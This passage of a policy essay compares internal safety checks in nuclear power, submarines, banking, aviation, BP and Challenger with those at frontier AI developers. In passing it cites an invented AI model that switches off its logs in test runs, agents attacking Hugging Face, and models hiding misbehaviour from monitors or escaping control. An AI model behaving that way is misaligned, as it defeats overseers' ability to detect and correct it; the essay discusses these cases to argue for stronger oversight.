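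SB 53 protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so the engineer in the invented company who phoned a director about the disabled logs might not qualify. The act covers reports to California's attorney general, federal authorities, and managers or colleagues who can investigate the problem, but not reports to journalists or to nonprofits such as METR. If Korbak sued, his messages to METR would probably not count as protected reports. His warnings inside OpenAI might, although the company would say that it dismissed him for something else.

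Federal law protects employees of public companies who report that their employer has misled shareholders. This has applied to Anthropic since November, so an employee who reports that the company's statements about safety are false may be protected. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bipartisan bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would also protect staff nationwide who report a company's failure to deal with a substantial and specific danger from AI. Employers could not make staff sign that protection away.

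Confidentiality agreements discourage people from speaking even when the law protects them. An employee may show trade secrets in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of the law. This protection does not apply if she explains the same danger to the public, and she has often promised to keep secret the technical details that would make her believable.

Employees who raise an alarm may also lose a lot of money. AI companies pay staff partly in shares that vest, or become theirs, over several years. A researcher with $4 million of shares vesting evenly over four years would lose $3 million if the company dismissed her after one year. Until 2024, staff leaving OpenAI forfeited even their vested shares, which often made up most of their pay, unless they signed a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, according to *Miles Brundage resigned from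 OpenAI*. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, refused to sign and made the terms public. OpenAI then dropped them and said it would not take back anyone's vested shares. Employees can still lose their unvested shares, which gives them a strong reason to keep quiet.

### Internal audit

Whistleblowers must be willing to risk their careers, whereas internal auditors look for failures and report them as a normal part of their job.

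Many banks and other large companies manage risk using the "three lines model" promoted by the Institute of Internal Auditors, a global professional body. Business managers take risks and are responsible for controlling them. Risk and compliance staff set standards and advise and challenge those managers, but they usually answer to the same chief executive. Internal auditors check the work of both groups and report to the board. AI companies tend to blur these roles, because the same safety team may build a safeguard, test it and advise on whether it is good enough.

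*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, December 2025) sets out what auditors might do at a frontier developer. They could check whether tests for dangerous capabilities reflect how a model behaves. They could also examine the systems around the model, for instance whether monitoring produces alerts that staff act on. And they could check how the company makes decisions, including whether managers follow the safety framework and whether bad news reaches the board.

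Months before the launch, an auditor at the invented company would have asked who must be told about a failed test and how quickly. She would have found no procedure and told the directors, without rerunning the 50 tests. At OpenAI, an auditor might have heard the complaints about poor monitoring and taken them to the board, bypassing the executives who wanted the tests to move fast.

Gomez and colleagues favour a chief audit executive inside the company who brings in outside specialists when needed. Employees can examine secret material without it leaving the company, while the outsiders supply expertise and some independence. A purely internal team may not look independent. It might also have to recruit from the safety teams and then audit controls that its members had recently designed. A fully outsourced team would avoid some of these problems, but the company would have to share its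 secrets more widely, and the audit firm might want to sell it other services.

A more basic difficulty is that companies release AI models faster than they normally carry out audits. Companies normally audit even their riskiest areas only once a year. Gomez and colleagues put the gap between major AI releases at about 110 days, so an annual audit would happen about once every three releases. A rapid review takes six to eight weeks, about half that gap. Findings about a model also go out of date quickly as users discover new ways around its safeguards. Findings about how a company makes decisions last longer, but they can be falsely reassuring. Equifax, an American credit agency, had risk registers and incident policies but failed to fix known flaws before hackers broke into its systems in 2017.

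Jonas Schuett, who made an early case for internal audit at AI developers, also questioned how much independence auditors could have in fast-moving companies run by their founders. Even independent auditors can't stop a release. They can make sure that directors know of a problem, but directors can satisfy Delaware law by monitoring the problem even if managers are slow to fix it, as the second Boeing case showed.

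No leading AI developer has publicly shown that internal auditors test its safeguards against catastrophe. Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that assurance at these companies, internal or external, extended beyond particular models and security certificates to company-wide risk management. Microsoft comes fairly close on paper, since its February 2025 framework says its frontier models are subject to independent internal audit. Alphabet and Meta also have internal auditors, but neither company has said that its auditors check decisions to release dangerous models.

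The New York Stock Exchange requires listed companies to have an internal audit function, but Nasdaq, where Anthropic's shares trade, does not. The European Union's code of practice requires developers that sign it to make someone responsible for checking whether they manage systemic risk adequately, and to report the results to the board or an equivalent body. Each company chooses who does the checking.

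## When have internal checks worked in other dangerous industries?

Nuclear utilities have used inspectors from other companies' plants, the US Navy has used engineers who could refuse to sign off, some banks have used senior risk officers, and airlines have used pilots' reports of their own mistakes. These internal checks seem to have made the organisations safer. But someone outside usually had the power to punish the organisation as well, so it is hard to tell how much the internal check achieved.

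### Nuclear operators who inspect one another

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission urged the industry to enforce its own standards as well as follow the regulator's, and that December the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). *Changing Business as Usual*, a chapter of the 2011 report by the national commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, describes how the institute worked by then.

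INPO inspected each site every two years. A team of about 20 people spent two weeks on the plant's data and two more at the plant. A third of them were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other companies for that inspection alone. They watched operators work in a simulator and examined maintenance, training and how well staff corrected known faults. INPO then graded the site from 1, the best, to 5. It still has about 60 people on loan from the industry alongside 300 staff, according to *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (Gallier, 2026).

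Once a year, INPO's president met privately with the utilities' chief executives and showed them every site's grade. If a plant got a 4, its chief executive had to explain why on the spot. A 5 meant problems serious enough to trigger a shutdown, and INPO had not given one since the late 1980s. Managers can often persuade their own directors that a problem is minor, but persuading 25 people who run the same kind of plant is much harder. INPO did not publish the grades, though it told the nuclear regulator, the NRC, about serious problems at particular plants.

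Rees's *Hostages of Each Other*, the standard history of INPO, treats it as a surprising success for self-regulation. Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power* explains that the book's title comes from the industry leaders' sense that they depended on one another's conduct. After Three Mile Island, they had good reason to think that another accident anywhere could turn the public against every plant.

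Insurance also gave nuclear operators a financial reason to care about safety. By 1984, the insurer Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited required at least one utility, Philadelphia Electric, to share all of INPO's reports on the utility's plants. An insurer can use such reports to decide whether to charge more or refuse cover. The Price-Anderson Act also makes every reactor operator contribute if a major accident at any plant costs more than that plant's own insurance covers. Reddy argues in an essay on AI insurance that this requirement gave each operator a stake in how safely the others worked.

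### What INPO did at Peach Bottom

Peer pressure worked slowly at Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. In December 1984, INPO's inspectors told the company's leaders that performance was declining. A year later they gave the plant the lowest grade, and INPO's president, Zack Pate, wrote to the chief executive that its standards were "unacceptably low". Pate also visited him to complain about an incident in which operators had mishandled the reactor's control rods. In late 1986 the grade rose to 4, and the plant kept running.

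The NRC shut Peach Bottom on 31 March 1987, after hearing that operators were sleeping on shift. INPO's staff had visited four times since the end of 1984 and correctly reported poor supervision, but they had not discovered the sleeping, probably because operators stay awake when inspectors are in the room. Six General Electric engineers found out because the company running the plant had hired them to work alongside the operators and make them more professional. The engineers told managers, without result, and then went to the NRC. In interviews, staff told the company about video games and rubber-band fights in the control room, and about one occasion when everyone there was asleep.

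INPO had more effect after the shutdown. On 11 January 1988, Pate wrote to a committee of the company's directors that the operators' behaviour was "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation". He blamed head office, where nobody seemed to have lost a job. He enclosed a copy of the letter for every director and asked the company to send copies to its insurer, the plant's co-owners and the NRC. Austin, the company's president, forwarded it to the NRC on 29 January with a note that accepted full responsibility but said the letter raised no new issues of substance (Austin, 1988). He resigned five days later, according to Three Mile Island Alert, a local watchdog group. By then the shutdown had reportedly cost the company $58 million.

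INPO could not close the plant or fire anyone. Pate's letter mattered because directors, insurers and regulators trusted INPO's judgement, and because the NRC had already shut the plant down, which stopped it from earning money. The shutdown came more than two years after INPO's first warning, and an AI developer might release half a dozen models in that time.

Pate also thought the company's recovery plan had too many monitors outside the normal chain of command, from quality inspectors on every shift to consultants for the board. He feared that staff would conclude top managers didn't trust the people running the plant, and that those people would feel less responsible. An AI company that responds to each incident by adding another committee could make the same mistake. But Pate's advice has limits, because outsiders on shift had exposed the sleeping operators when managers and visiting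 inspectors had not.

INPO's inspections also failed to prevent severe damage at Davis-Besse, a reactor in Ohio. In March 2002, workers found that acid from leaking cooling water had eaten a hole through the thick steel of the reactor's lid. Only a stainless-steel lining less than half an inch thick held back the high-pressure water. Greenpeace, which campaigns against nuclear power, cites this near miss as evidence against INPO and says INPO has no public transparency. Years of peer inspection had indeed missed the damage, and so had the NRC. NRC staff had wanted the plant to shut for an inspection by the end of 2001, but the agency let the owner wait until February 2002.

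No American power reactor has melted down since 1979, but this is weaker evidence for INPO than it sounds. About 100 reactors over 47 years make roughly 4,700 reactor-years. If each reactor had a 1 in 5,000 chance of melting down each year, twice the NRC's benchmark, there would still have been about a 40% chance of no meltdowns in that period. Emergency shutdowns are a better measure because they happen far more often. They became much rarer in the 1980s and 1990s, but the NRC had also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, so INPO may not deserve all the credit. Devanney, a blogger who thinks INPO regulates plants far better than the NRC does, credits INPO with bringing the worst plants closer to the best. But he attributes much of the rise in plants' output in the 1980s to demand catching up with an overbuilt industry.

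### Submarines and the power to refuse a signature

Officials in the US Navy's submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, have a power that INPO lacks. The Navy created the programme after the USS Thresher sank during a deep test dive on 10 April 1963, killing all 129 people aboard.

The exact cause of the Thresher's sinking is unknown, but *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (Sullivan, 2003) gave Congress the Navy's best account. The submarine had about 3,000 brazed pipe joints exposed to full sea pressure. During its last overhaul, a shipyard checked 145 of them with a new ultrasonic test, on condition that the checks did not delay the vessel. Fourteen per cent were substandard, which suggests that more than 400 were bad across the submarine, but it went to sea anyway. One or more joints probably burst, and the spray shorted out electrical equipment and shut down the reactor. Ice then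 seems to have blocked the air pipes the crew needed to surface.

SUBSAFE divides responsibility between three independent offices. A programme manager manages cost, schedule and quality. A technical authority sets the engineering standards and rules on any exceptions, so the manager can choose only from designs the authority considers acceptable. A safety and quality office audits the work. Before a submarine leaves for sea trials, the manager must present the evidence for its safety to the other two offices, and any of the three can stop the process until someone resolves the problem.

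The Navy requires workers to sign records of the welds, materials and tests, and if a record is missing, it won't certify the work, however well it was done. The people who want a submarine to sail therefore have to prove that it meets the standard, and an engineer who has doubts doesn't have to prove that it is dangerous. Under such a rule, the invented AI company could not have launched its model on Tuesday with four failed runs unexplained, so nobody would have needed to phone a director.

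The Navy lost 16 submarines to non-combat causes between 1915 and 1963, about one every three years. It has lost only one at sea since then, the USS Scorpion in 1968, with 99 men aboard. The Navy had not certified the Scorpion under SUBSAFE, and Sullivan said the evidence pointed to a cause that the programme would not have prevented. He told Congress that no certified submarine had ever been lost, and DVIDS, the US military's media service, has since repeated the claim. However, an arsonist destroyed the USS Miami in dry dock in 2012.

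The comparison makes SUBSAFE look more effective than it was, because the earlier losses include primitive boats from the First World War. Only three of the 16 losses came after 1945, one every six years. At that rate the Navy would still have lost about ten submarines since 1963, so the improvement is too large to explain by luck. Better navigation and sturdier designs must explain some of it. A volunteer team that studied thousands of pages of declassified records concluded that SUBSAFE could have prevented the loss of the Thresher, according to the U.S. Naval Institute.

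Success made people careless about SUBSAFE, the US Navy's submarine safety program. A review in the mid-1980s found that staff had begun to treat its requirements as goals. The Navy had just made the safety office more independent. It now trains people every year with a two-minute recording of a submarine's hull collapsing, and AI developers don't yet have a comparable recording for training new staff.

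The Navy doesn't earn more by sending a submarine to sea early, or lose customers to a rival by sending one late. It still feels pressure over schedules, as the inspection of the Thresher's joints showed. But the private companies that make its parts do have a profit motive. For about three decades, until 2017, a metallurgist at a foundry in Tacoma, Washington, falsified test results for more than 240 batches of steel used in castings for submarine hulls. She pleaded guilty to fraud in 2021. The Navy required signed records, but this didn't help because the records were false.

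### Banks that gave risk officers more standing

Bank traders can earn large bonuses by taking risks that pay off in most years but ruin the bank in a bad one. A risk officer is supposed to restrain them, but some banks may appoint one only to satisfy regulators and leave the power with the traders.

Ellul and Yerramilli (2013), in *Stronger risk controls, lower risk*, tested whether a risk officer's standing matters. They studied 72 listed American banking groups, which held 78% of the banking system's assets in 2007, and built a six-part index from company filings between 1994 and 2009. Four parts cover whether the bank has a chief risk officer, whether the officer is an executive, whether the officer is among the bank's five best-paid people, and how the officer's pay compares with the chief executive's. The other two cover whether an independent director on the board's risk committee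 has experience in finance and whether the committee meets more often than average. The researchers weighted the parts using principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, rather than choosing the weights themselves.

The main measure of danger was "tail risk", the average fall in a bank's share price on its worst 5% of trading days each year. Banks that scored one standard deviation higher on the index before the financial crisis had about 11% less tail risk in 2007 and 2008. They also had fewer bad loans and better returns. Over the whole period from 1995 to 2010, the same difference in score went with 5% to 13% less tail risk. The effect is useful but modest, since a bank with the average tail risk of 4.7% would have had 4.1% to 4.4% instead.

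By 2008 every bank in the sample had a chief risk officer, so having one couldn't explain why some did better. When Ellul and Yerramilli separated the parts of the index, the lower tail risk and smaller share of bad loans in the crisis seemed to come mainly from better board oversight, while the officer's relative pay was more closely linked to profitability. They also found that banks with strong controls held fewer risky mortgage securities, but this result disappeared once they allowed more fully for bank size. The evidence that these banks fared better is therefore stronger than the evidence of how their risk officers achieved it.

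A cautious bank may both hire a powerful risk officer and avoid dangerous loans, so the officer may not be the cause of its safety. There is some support for this explanation. The banks that suffered most in the Russian financial crisis of 1998 had weaker controls than other banks in the following years and did not strengthen them any faster, which suggests that their attitude to risk was fixed. Ellul and Yerramilli tried to address this problem by comparing each bank with itself over time, which removes the effect of any permanent culture.

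Ellul and Yerramilli also predicted each bank's controls from how much other banks of similar size had strengthened theirs after 1998. This should separate the effect of the controls from the bank's own preferences, as long as the other banks' changes affected its risk only through its controls. That assumption may not hold, because banks of similar size often face the same regulators and markets. The results were still in the same direction, but they conclude only that a bank's changing appetite for risk can't fully explain the results.

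An AI company could easily copy this arrangement by making its head of safety one of its best-paid executives and putting directors who understand AI on an active risk committee. But the study measured losses to the banks' shareholders. A good risk officer saves a bank's owners money, whereas an AI company's head of safety may have to cost the owners money to protect everyone else. High pay could make that harder if much of it comes in shares.

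### Pilots who report their own mistakes

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early on its way into Washington's Dulles airport and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. The crew told United, which warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's pilots.

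The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a national reporting scheme the next year. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which can't punish them, began collecting the reports instead. Its staff remove identifying details before sharing a report. A pilot who breaks a rule unintentionally and reports it within ten days can normally avoid a fine or suspension, even if the FAA learns of the violation another way. This protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes, or pilots whom the FAA has found in violation during the previous five years.

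Legal protection can make staff more willing to report errors. Danish air traffic controllers used to file about 15 reports a year. In 2001, Denmark passed a law promising them confidentiality and freedom from punishment for what they reported, and they filed more than 900 reports in the first year of the new system. The law also made it an offence not to report an incident, so protection wasn't the only reason for the increase. But the controllers had clearly known about far more errors than they had been willing to admit.

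It is harder to show that the extra reports prevent crashes. In the United States, a partnership between airlines and the FAA estimated that the risk of death on commercial flights fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008. Airlines expanded their confidential reporting in those years, but they also installed better equipment to warn pilots of high ground. Reports also don't help if nobody acts on them. In January 2025 an army helicopter collided with an airliner near Washington's Reagan National Airport, and 67 people died. Investigators found that the FAA already had data on 85 very close encounters between helicopters and airliners there in little more than three years.

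Safety staff at AI companies have much less protection than these pilots, even in California. A body like NASA's could take reports in confidence, remove trade secrets and warn other developers. If OpenAI's suspicions about its hacking test in June 2026 had reached the rest of the industry that week, Anthropic and other developers might have checked their own tests more closely.

### Would the same conditions hold for AI?

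Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025), in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, are fairly hopeful about copying aviation and nuclear power. They draw four lessons from each industry and argue that voluntary safety schemes could make good use of AI companies' expertise. Much depends on whether the conditions that helped the aviation and nuclear schemes also exist in AI.

Nuclear utilities accepted inspection by INPO because they recognized that any one utility's actions affect all the others, according to the NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report*. Most of them also had regional monopolies in 1979, so they lost little by showing other companies how they worked. AI developers, by contrast, compete for the same customers and keep their designs secret. So far, one developer's failure doesn't seem to hurt the others much either. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in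 July 2026, and four months later Anthropic still raised $81 billion from investors. RAND, in a study of AI security, also doubts that self-regulation is adequate under such competitive pressure.

Even in nuclear power, where every American utility with a nuclear plant belongs to INPO, several start-ups are balking at membership, according to *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026). *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO* (Nuclear News, 2026) reports that the first of the new reactor companies joined only in July. An AI institute without the newest developers, or those in China, would have no influence over some of the companies its members worry about most.

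A law could give AI developers some common interest in safety, as the Price-Anderson Act did for nuclear plant operators. If five developers each owed $20 billion after a catastrophe at any one of them, they would have a strong reason to ask about one another's safeguards. But their combined payments would cover only 0.1% of the $100 trillion disaster in the earlier example.

Peer pressure works much better when a public authority can shut a company down. Pate had been warning Philadelphia Electric's leaders for years, but the company's president resigned only after the NRC had closed the plant. *Changing Business as Usual* concludes that an industry's self-policing can supplement government oversight but not replace it. It cites a voluntary SEC programme that let the largest investment banks assess their own risks from 2004 until the SEC's chairman ended it in 2008, calling it "fundamentally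 flawed". No US agency licenses frontier models the way the NRC licenses reactors, so an AI version of INPO would have no comparable regulator to turn to if a developer ignored it.

Inspectors also need warning signs they can measure. AI companies have plenty, such as agents' attempts to reach forbidden systems and the number of actions that monitors block. A drop in these numbers could mean that the models have become safer or that they have become better at hiding misbehaviour. The inspectors at Peach Bottom had a similar problem, since the operators could see them coming. The General Electric engineers did better because they were there on ordinary shifts. For AI, this is a reason to prefer constant monitoring of real work to tests before release. A model might learn to behave well under constant monitoring too, but it would have to behave well all the time unless it found a gap.

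The reforms in nuclear power, submarines and aviation all followed accidents that the industries survived. The Navy set up SUBSAFE within two months of losing the Thresher, and the utilities founded INPO nine months after the Three Mile Island accident, which caused no immediate deaths. An AI developer that permanently lost control of a very capable model might not get a chance to reform. This makes smaller incidents especially valuable, such as the attack on Hugging Face, which showed that controls had failed but left everyone able to fix them.

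The power to withhold approval is probably the easiest condition to copy. A company could require three signatures before every release, from the head of the product, a technical authority who sets the safety standards and an auditor who checks the evidence, and let any of them refuse. It wouldn't need its competitors' cooperation or a new science of alignment, although the signatures would provide less assurance if the tests were misleading. But the company's leaders could abolish the rule or replace whoever refused to sign. By contrast, a Navy submarine's programme manager can't rewrite a standard that is holding up the submarine and isn't the technical authority's boss.

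## When have internal checks failed in other dangerous industries?

Boeing could not sell the 737 MAX until specialist engineers had approved its design, but many of those engineers worked for Boeing. They could refuse to sign, like the officials who can stop a US submarine from sailing, but two of the aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. At BP and at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's boosters, staff warned of a serious danger before people died. These cases show how a check can fail, but they are much weaker evidence of how often checks fail, because investigators rarely study a company where nothing went wrong.

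### Boeing's engineers and the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) cannot examine every part of a new airliner itself, so it lets some of the manufacturer's employees certify designs on its behalf. These employees are supposed to put the FAA's rules before the company's interests, but the company pays them and decides their promotions.

The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which could push its nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down without pilot input. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), MCAS relied on only one of the two sensors measuring the aircraft's angle to the oncoming air. On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta set off MCAS more than 20 times before the aircraft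 crashed into the sea, killing 189 people. In March 2019, the same kind of fault brought down an Ethiopian Airlines flight, killing 157.

Another crew had survived the fault on the same Lion Air aircraft the day before the first crash. A third pilot travelling in the cockpit told them to cut the electrical power to the part of the tail that MCAS was moving. The captain recorded several warnings in the maintenance log but left out the step that had saved them, so the next crew did not know about it.

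The aviation rule against catastrophic single failures did not stop this design, because Boeing did not class an MCAS failure as catastrophic. It assumed that pilots would correct one within about four seconds. In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds and judged the result catastrophic. Some of the Boeing employees who certified designs on the FAA's behalf knew about this test, but the FAA does not appear to have known.

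Boeing also had a financial reason to treat MCAS as a minor change. It had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each aircraft if Southwest's pilots needed simulator training to fly the MAX. In November 2016, Boeing surveyed the employees who did certification work on the FAA's behalf, and 39% reported undue pressure while 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Four months before the FAA certified the aircraft, managers therefore had evidence that these employees were not independent.

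The engineers could withhold approval, but they depended on Boeing, the company they were checking, and they did not pass on an important test result. Boeing's board could not make up for this because it had no committee responsible for aircraft safety, one of the gaps that later led a Delaware judge to let shareholders sue.

The FAA also failed when it had both the information and the power to act. After the first crash, its staff estimated that the MAX could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if Boeing changed nothing, but the FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists production pressure and a "culture of concealment" among the investigators' main explanations. The committee's report may have a political slant because Democratic staff wrote it, but they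 drew on about 600,000 pages of records and also described allegations of poor maintenance at both airlines.

### What Boeing's reforms left in place

Congress ordered an expert review of Boeing's safety reforms. The review began before the door-panel accident of January 2024, according to AviationPros' *FAA Panel Review Indicates Gaps in ‘Boeing’s Safety Journey’* (2024). The experts read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents and drew on seven surveys and over 250 interviews for the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review*.

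Boeing had reorganised the management of the thousand or more employees who certify for the FAA, which gave other managers fewer chances to interfere. But the panel found that managers could still punish these employees through their pay or by ranking them higher for furlough. Some engineers had little or no contact with their new supervisors and still reported to the old ones.

Boeing had also set up a reporting system called Speak Up, but employees doubted it was anonymous and preferred to tell their managers. A manager might then investigate a complaint from their own team. OpenAI's safety staff may have similar doubts about speaking up since the company dismissed three of their colleagues.

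The panel asked Boeing for figures showing whether the certification reforms had worked, and Boeing provided none. Product safety accounted for about 4% of the company's annual incentive award in 2022, or about $20,000 of an executive's $500,000 award. These findings come largely from interviews, and unhappy employees may have had more to say than contented ones, but that doesn't explain the missing figures.

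In September 2024, the FAA's *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024) accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations, nine of which applied wholly or partly to the FAA. One of those nine addressed cases in which FAA managers had made agreements with Boeing that overruled the certifying engineers without consulting them. When the regulator sides with the company in this way, employees gain little by resisting company pressure.

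### How a good injury record misled BP

On 23 March 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City restarted a tower that separates flammable liquids. They pumped liquid in for more than three hours without letting any out. A faulty gauge showed the level falling and an alarm failed to sound. The tower overflowed into a disposal system from the 1950s, which released the liquid into the open air instead of burning it off. A cloud of vapour caught fire, probably from an idling pickup truck, and the explosion killed 15 people in or near temporary offices that BP had placed nearby.

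The refinery had recently reported its best injury rate ever. The Baker panel (BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel, 2007) distinguished personal safety, which covers accidents such as falls and vehicle crashes that usually hurt one person at a time, from process safety. Process safety means keeping dangerous materials and energy under control, and its failures can kill many people at once. BP used injury rates to judge both, which the panel said gave it "a false sense of confidence".

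Suppose a refinery has 20 minor injuries a year and a 1 in 100 annual chance of an explosion that would kill 15 people. Managers make workers use seat belts and handrails, and injuries fall to 10. Meanwhile, they postpone maintenance, and the chance of an explosion doubles to 1 in 50. Expected deaths from explosions rise from 0.15 to 0.3 a year, but the refinery still has a 90% chance of going five years without one. Throughout that time, the managers could truthfully report that injuries had halved. An AI company could make the same mistake if it treated a fall in rude or inaccurate answers as evidence that its model was less likely to escape its controls.

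BP had better figures, but did not act on them effectively. *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's investigation of the Texas City disaster, reports that leaks and other releases at the refinery rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. By the end of 2004, the refinery had completed only a third of the actions recommended after its process safety incidents. The manager responsible for process safety said that completion rates had fallen since BP stopped counting them towards bonuses.

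Internal audit also identified safety problems at BP, but managers responded by emphasising compliance with rules. In March 2004, BP's auditors in London reported widespread tolerance of safety violations and a poor understanding of major hazards across the company. The head of refining told managers to check compliance with rules that mostly concerned personal safety. That November, leaders at the Texas City refinery showed supervisors a slide saying it was not a safe place to work, but their proposed actions again emphasised following work rules.

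Consultants then surveyed 1,080 employees and interviewed 112. They found an "exceptional degree of fear of catastrophic incidents" and heard from workers who thought managers were "too worried about seat belts". The refinery's head accepted the findings. On 17 March 2005, six days before the explosion, he told supervisors that the year's safety performance so far might be the best ever and that the refinery had just made a record profit of more than $1 billion.

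The refinery even had a rule, fixed in advance, that should have led to the disposal system's removal, but nobody with the power to enforce it did so. BP and Amoco, the previous owner, had standards that required safer equipment whenever they made major changes to such a system. Amoco replaced the system's old drum with a similar one in 1997. In 2002, BP's engineers proposed connecting it to a flare, which burns off escaping gas, but the company chose a cheaper option.

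A BP board committee monitored safety, and managers sent it annual reports from 1999 to 2005. The Baker panel found that managers combined figures from different sites as they passed them up the company, so even executives above the refineries no longer saw each site's results. A respectable average could therefore hide a dangerous refinery. The committee relied on what managers presented to it, much as OpenAI's directors had relied on Sam Altman.

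BP's top executives knew about some of the problems at the Texas City refinery. They had met its leaders after fatal accidents in 2004, and still ordered a 25% budget cut for 2005. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board concluded that the chief executive and board "did not exercise effective safety oversight". Its chairman, Carolyn Merritt, said they had either not received safety audits and risk information or failed to respond to them (Claims Journal, 2007). BP's own inquiry traced the problems no higher than the refinery's managers, according to EHS Today's *Anatomy of a Tragedy*. The difference between the two findings is a good reason not to let a company's managers make the final judgment on why a check failed.

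The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace regulator, had inspected the refinery several times without recognising the danger. It also chose which sites to inspect largely by their injury rates. After the explosion it found 301 serious violations and fined BP $21 million, about 2% of the refinery's profit in 2004.

### BP's second disaster

The Independent reported that BP accepted all ten of the Baker panel's recommendations, including an outside monitor for five years. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board also asked BP to appoint a director who understood process safety. These reforms focused on BP's American refineries because the accident had happened at one of them. In October 2009, OSHA proposed another $87 million in penalties, alleging that BP had not fixed hazards at Texas City.

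On 20 April 2010, while the monitor was still at work, gas escaped from a BP oil well in the Gulf of Mexico and exploded on the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig owned by Transocean. The explosion killed 11 people, and oil poured into the sea for 87 days. Earlier that day, visiting executives from both companies had congratulated the crew on seven years without an injury serious enough to keep anyone off work.

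The crew had tested whether the cement at the bottom of the well would hold back oil and gas. Pressure in the drill pipe should have stayed at zero but rose to 1,400 pounds per square inch. They repeated the test on a different pipe and saw no pressure there. They then accepted a mistaken explanation for the first reading and declared the test a success. Neither BP nor the regulator had a standard procedure for interpreting the result. A rule requiring the crew to stop at any unexplained pressure would have left them much less room to dismiss the reading.

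BP's board still had a safety committee when the rig exploded. The committee could question managers and review their reports, but it could not have known about a single evening's pressure reading. To prevent the disaster, directors would have had to insist months earlier on clear rules for pressure tests, or on an independent engineer with authority to stop the job. Admiral Frank Bowman, a member of the Baker panel and former head of the US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme, joined BP's board that November.

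Citing its injury statistics, Transocean told shareholders that 2010 had been its best year for safety, even though nine of its employees had died on the Deepwater Horizon that year. It also paid executives safety bonuses. After criticism, several of them gave the money to a fund for the victims' families.

### The night before Challenger

Morton Thiokol's engineers did nearly everything an internal check should do. On the evening of 27 January 1986, they advised NASA not to launch the space shuttle Challenger the next morning. Rubber rings sealed the joints of Thiokol's booster rockets, and the engineers feared that cold rubber would not spring back fast enough to hold in the burning gas. Gas had leaked past a seal on the coldest launch so far, when the joints were at about 53°F. The forecast was far colder, so the engineers advised waiting until it was at least that warm.

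NASA's managers objected. One said the recommendation appalled him. Another, Lawrence Mulloy, asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April, and complained that the company was inventing new launch criteria the night before a launch. Thiokol's staff left the call to confer. A senior executive told Robert Lund, the head of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, then approved the launch without giving the engineers a vote. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board.

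Thiokol could veto the launch, because a NASA official had said during the call that he would not launch against the contractor's advice. But the managers who held that veto also had to keep NASA happy as a customer, and NASA had been considering a second supplier. The presidential commission on the accident concluded that Thiokol's managers had changed their minds to accommodate a major customer, against their own engineers' views. No NASA safety staff took part in the call, and the officials who made the final decision to launch never heard about the dispute.

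The argument also wrongly put the burden of proof on Thiokol's engineers, who had to show that the launch would be unsafe and could not do so with the data they had. Under the Navy's submarine rules, their doubts would have been enough to delay the launch until someone could show it was safe.

In 1985, after finding serious damage to a seal, NASA placed a formal restriction on launches. Before each flight, someone had to either resolve the problem or formally waive the restriction. Mulloy waived it every time, including for Challenger's last flight. His job was to keep the booster programme moving, which gave him a strong reason to waive it.

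### How a warning sign becomes normal

The sociologist Diane Vaughan found in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that NASA's managers had mostly followed the agency's rules, and that the engineers themselves had accepted growing damage to the seals for years. The commission's account suggests that managers knowingly risked astronauts' lives to keep to a schedule. Vaughan began with a similar suspicion but rejected it.

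The original design assumed that hot gas would never reach the rings. After the second shuttle flight, in 1981, engineers found that it had burned one. They studied the damage, calculated that a ring could lose more rubber and still seal the joint, and judged the risk acceptable. When later flights came back with more damaged rings, the engineers compared the new damage with what they had already accepted, not with the original design. Vaughan called this the "normalisation of deviance", in which people gradually come to treat a departure from their own standards as normal because nothing terrible has happened yet.

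The invented AI company could drift in the same way. If it launched a model that had switched off its logs in 1 of 50 test runs, and no harm followed, its staff might treat 4 in 50 as a small change from an acceptable result. Each decision would look reasonable next to the one before, so the company could launch a model that disables its logs in 8% of test runs without anyone having decided that 8% was an acceptable rate.

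Vaughan explains the years before the Challenger launch better than the evening before it. By then, the engineers no longer treated the danger as normal, and managers overruled them after a customer complained. One can accept her account of how the problem grew and still blame those managers for leaving the engineers out of the decision.

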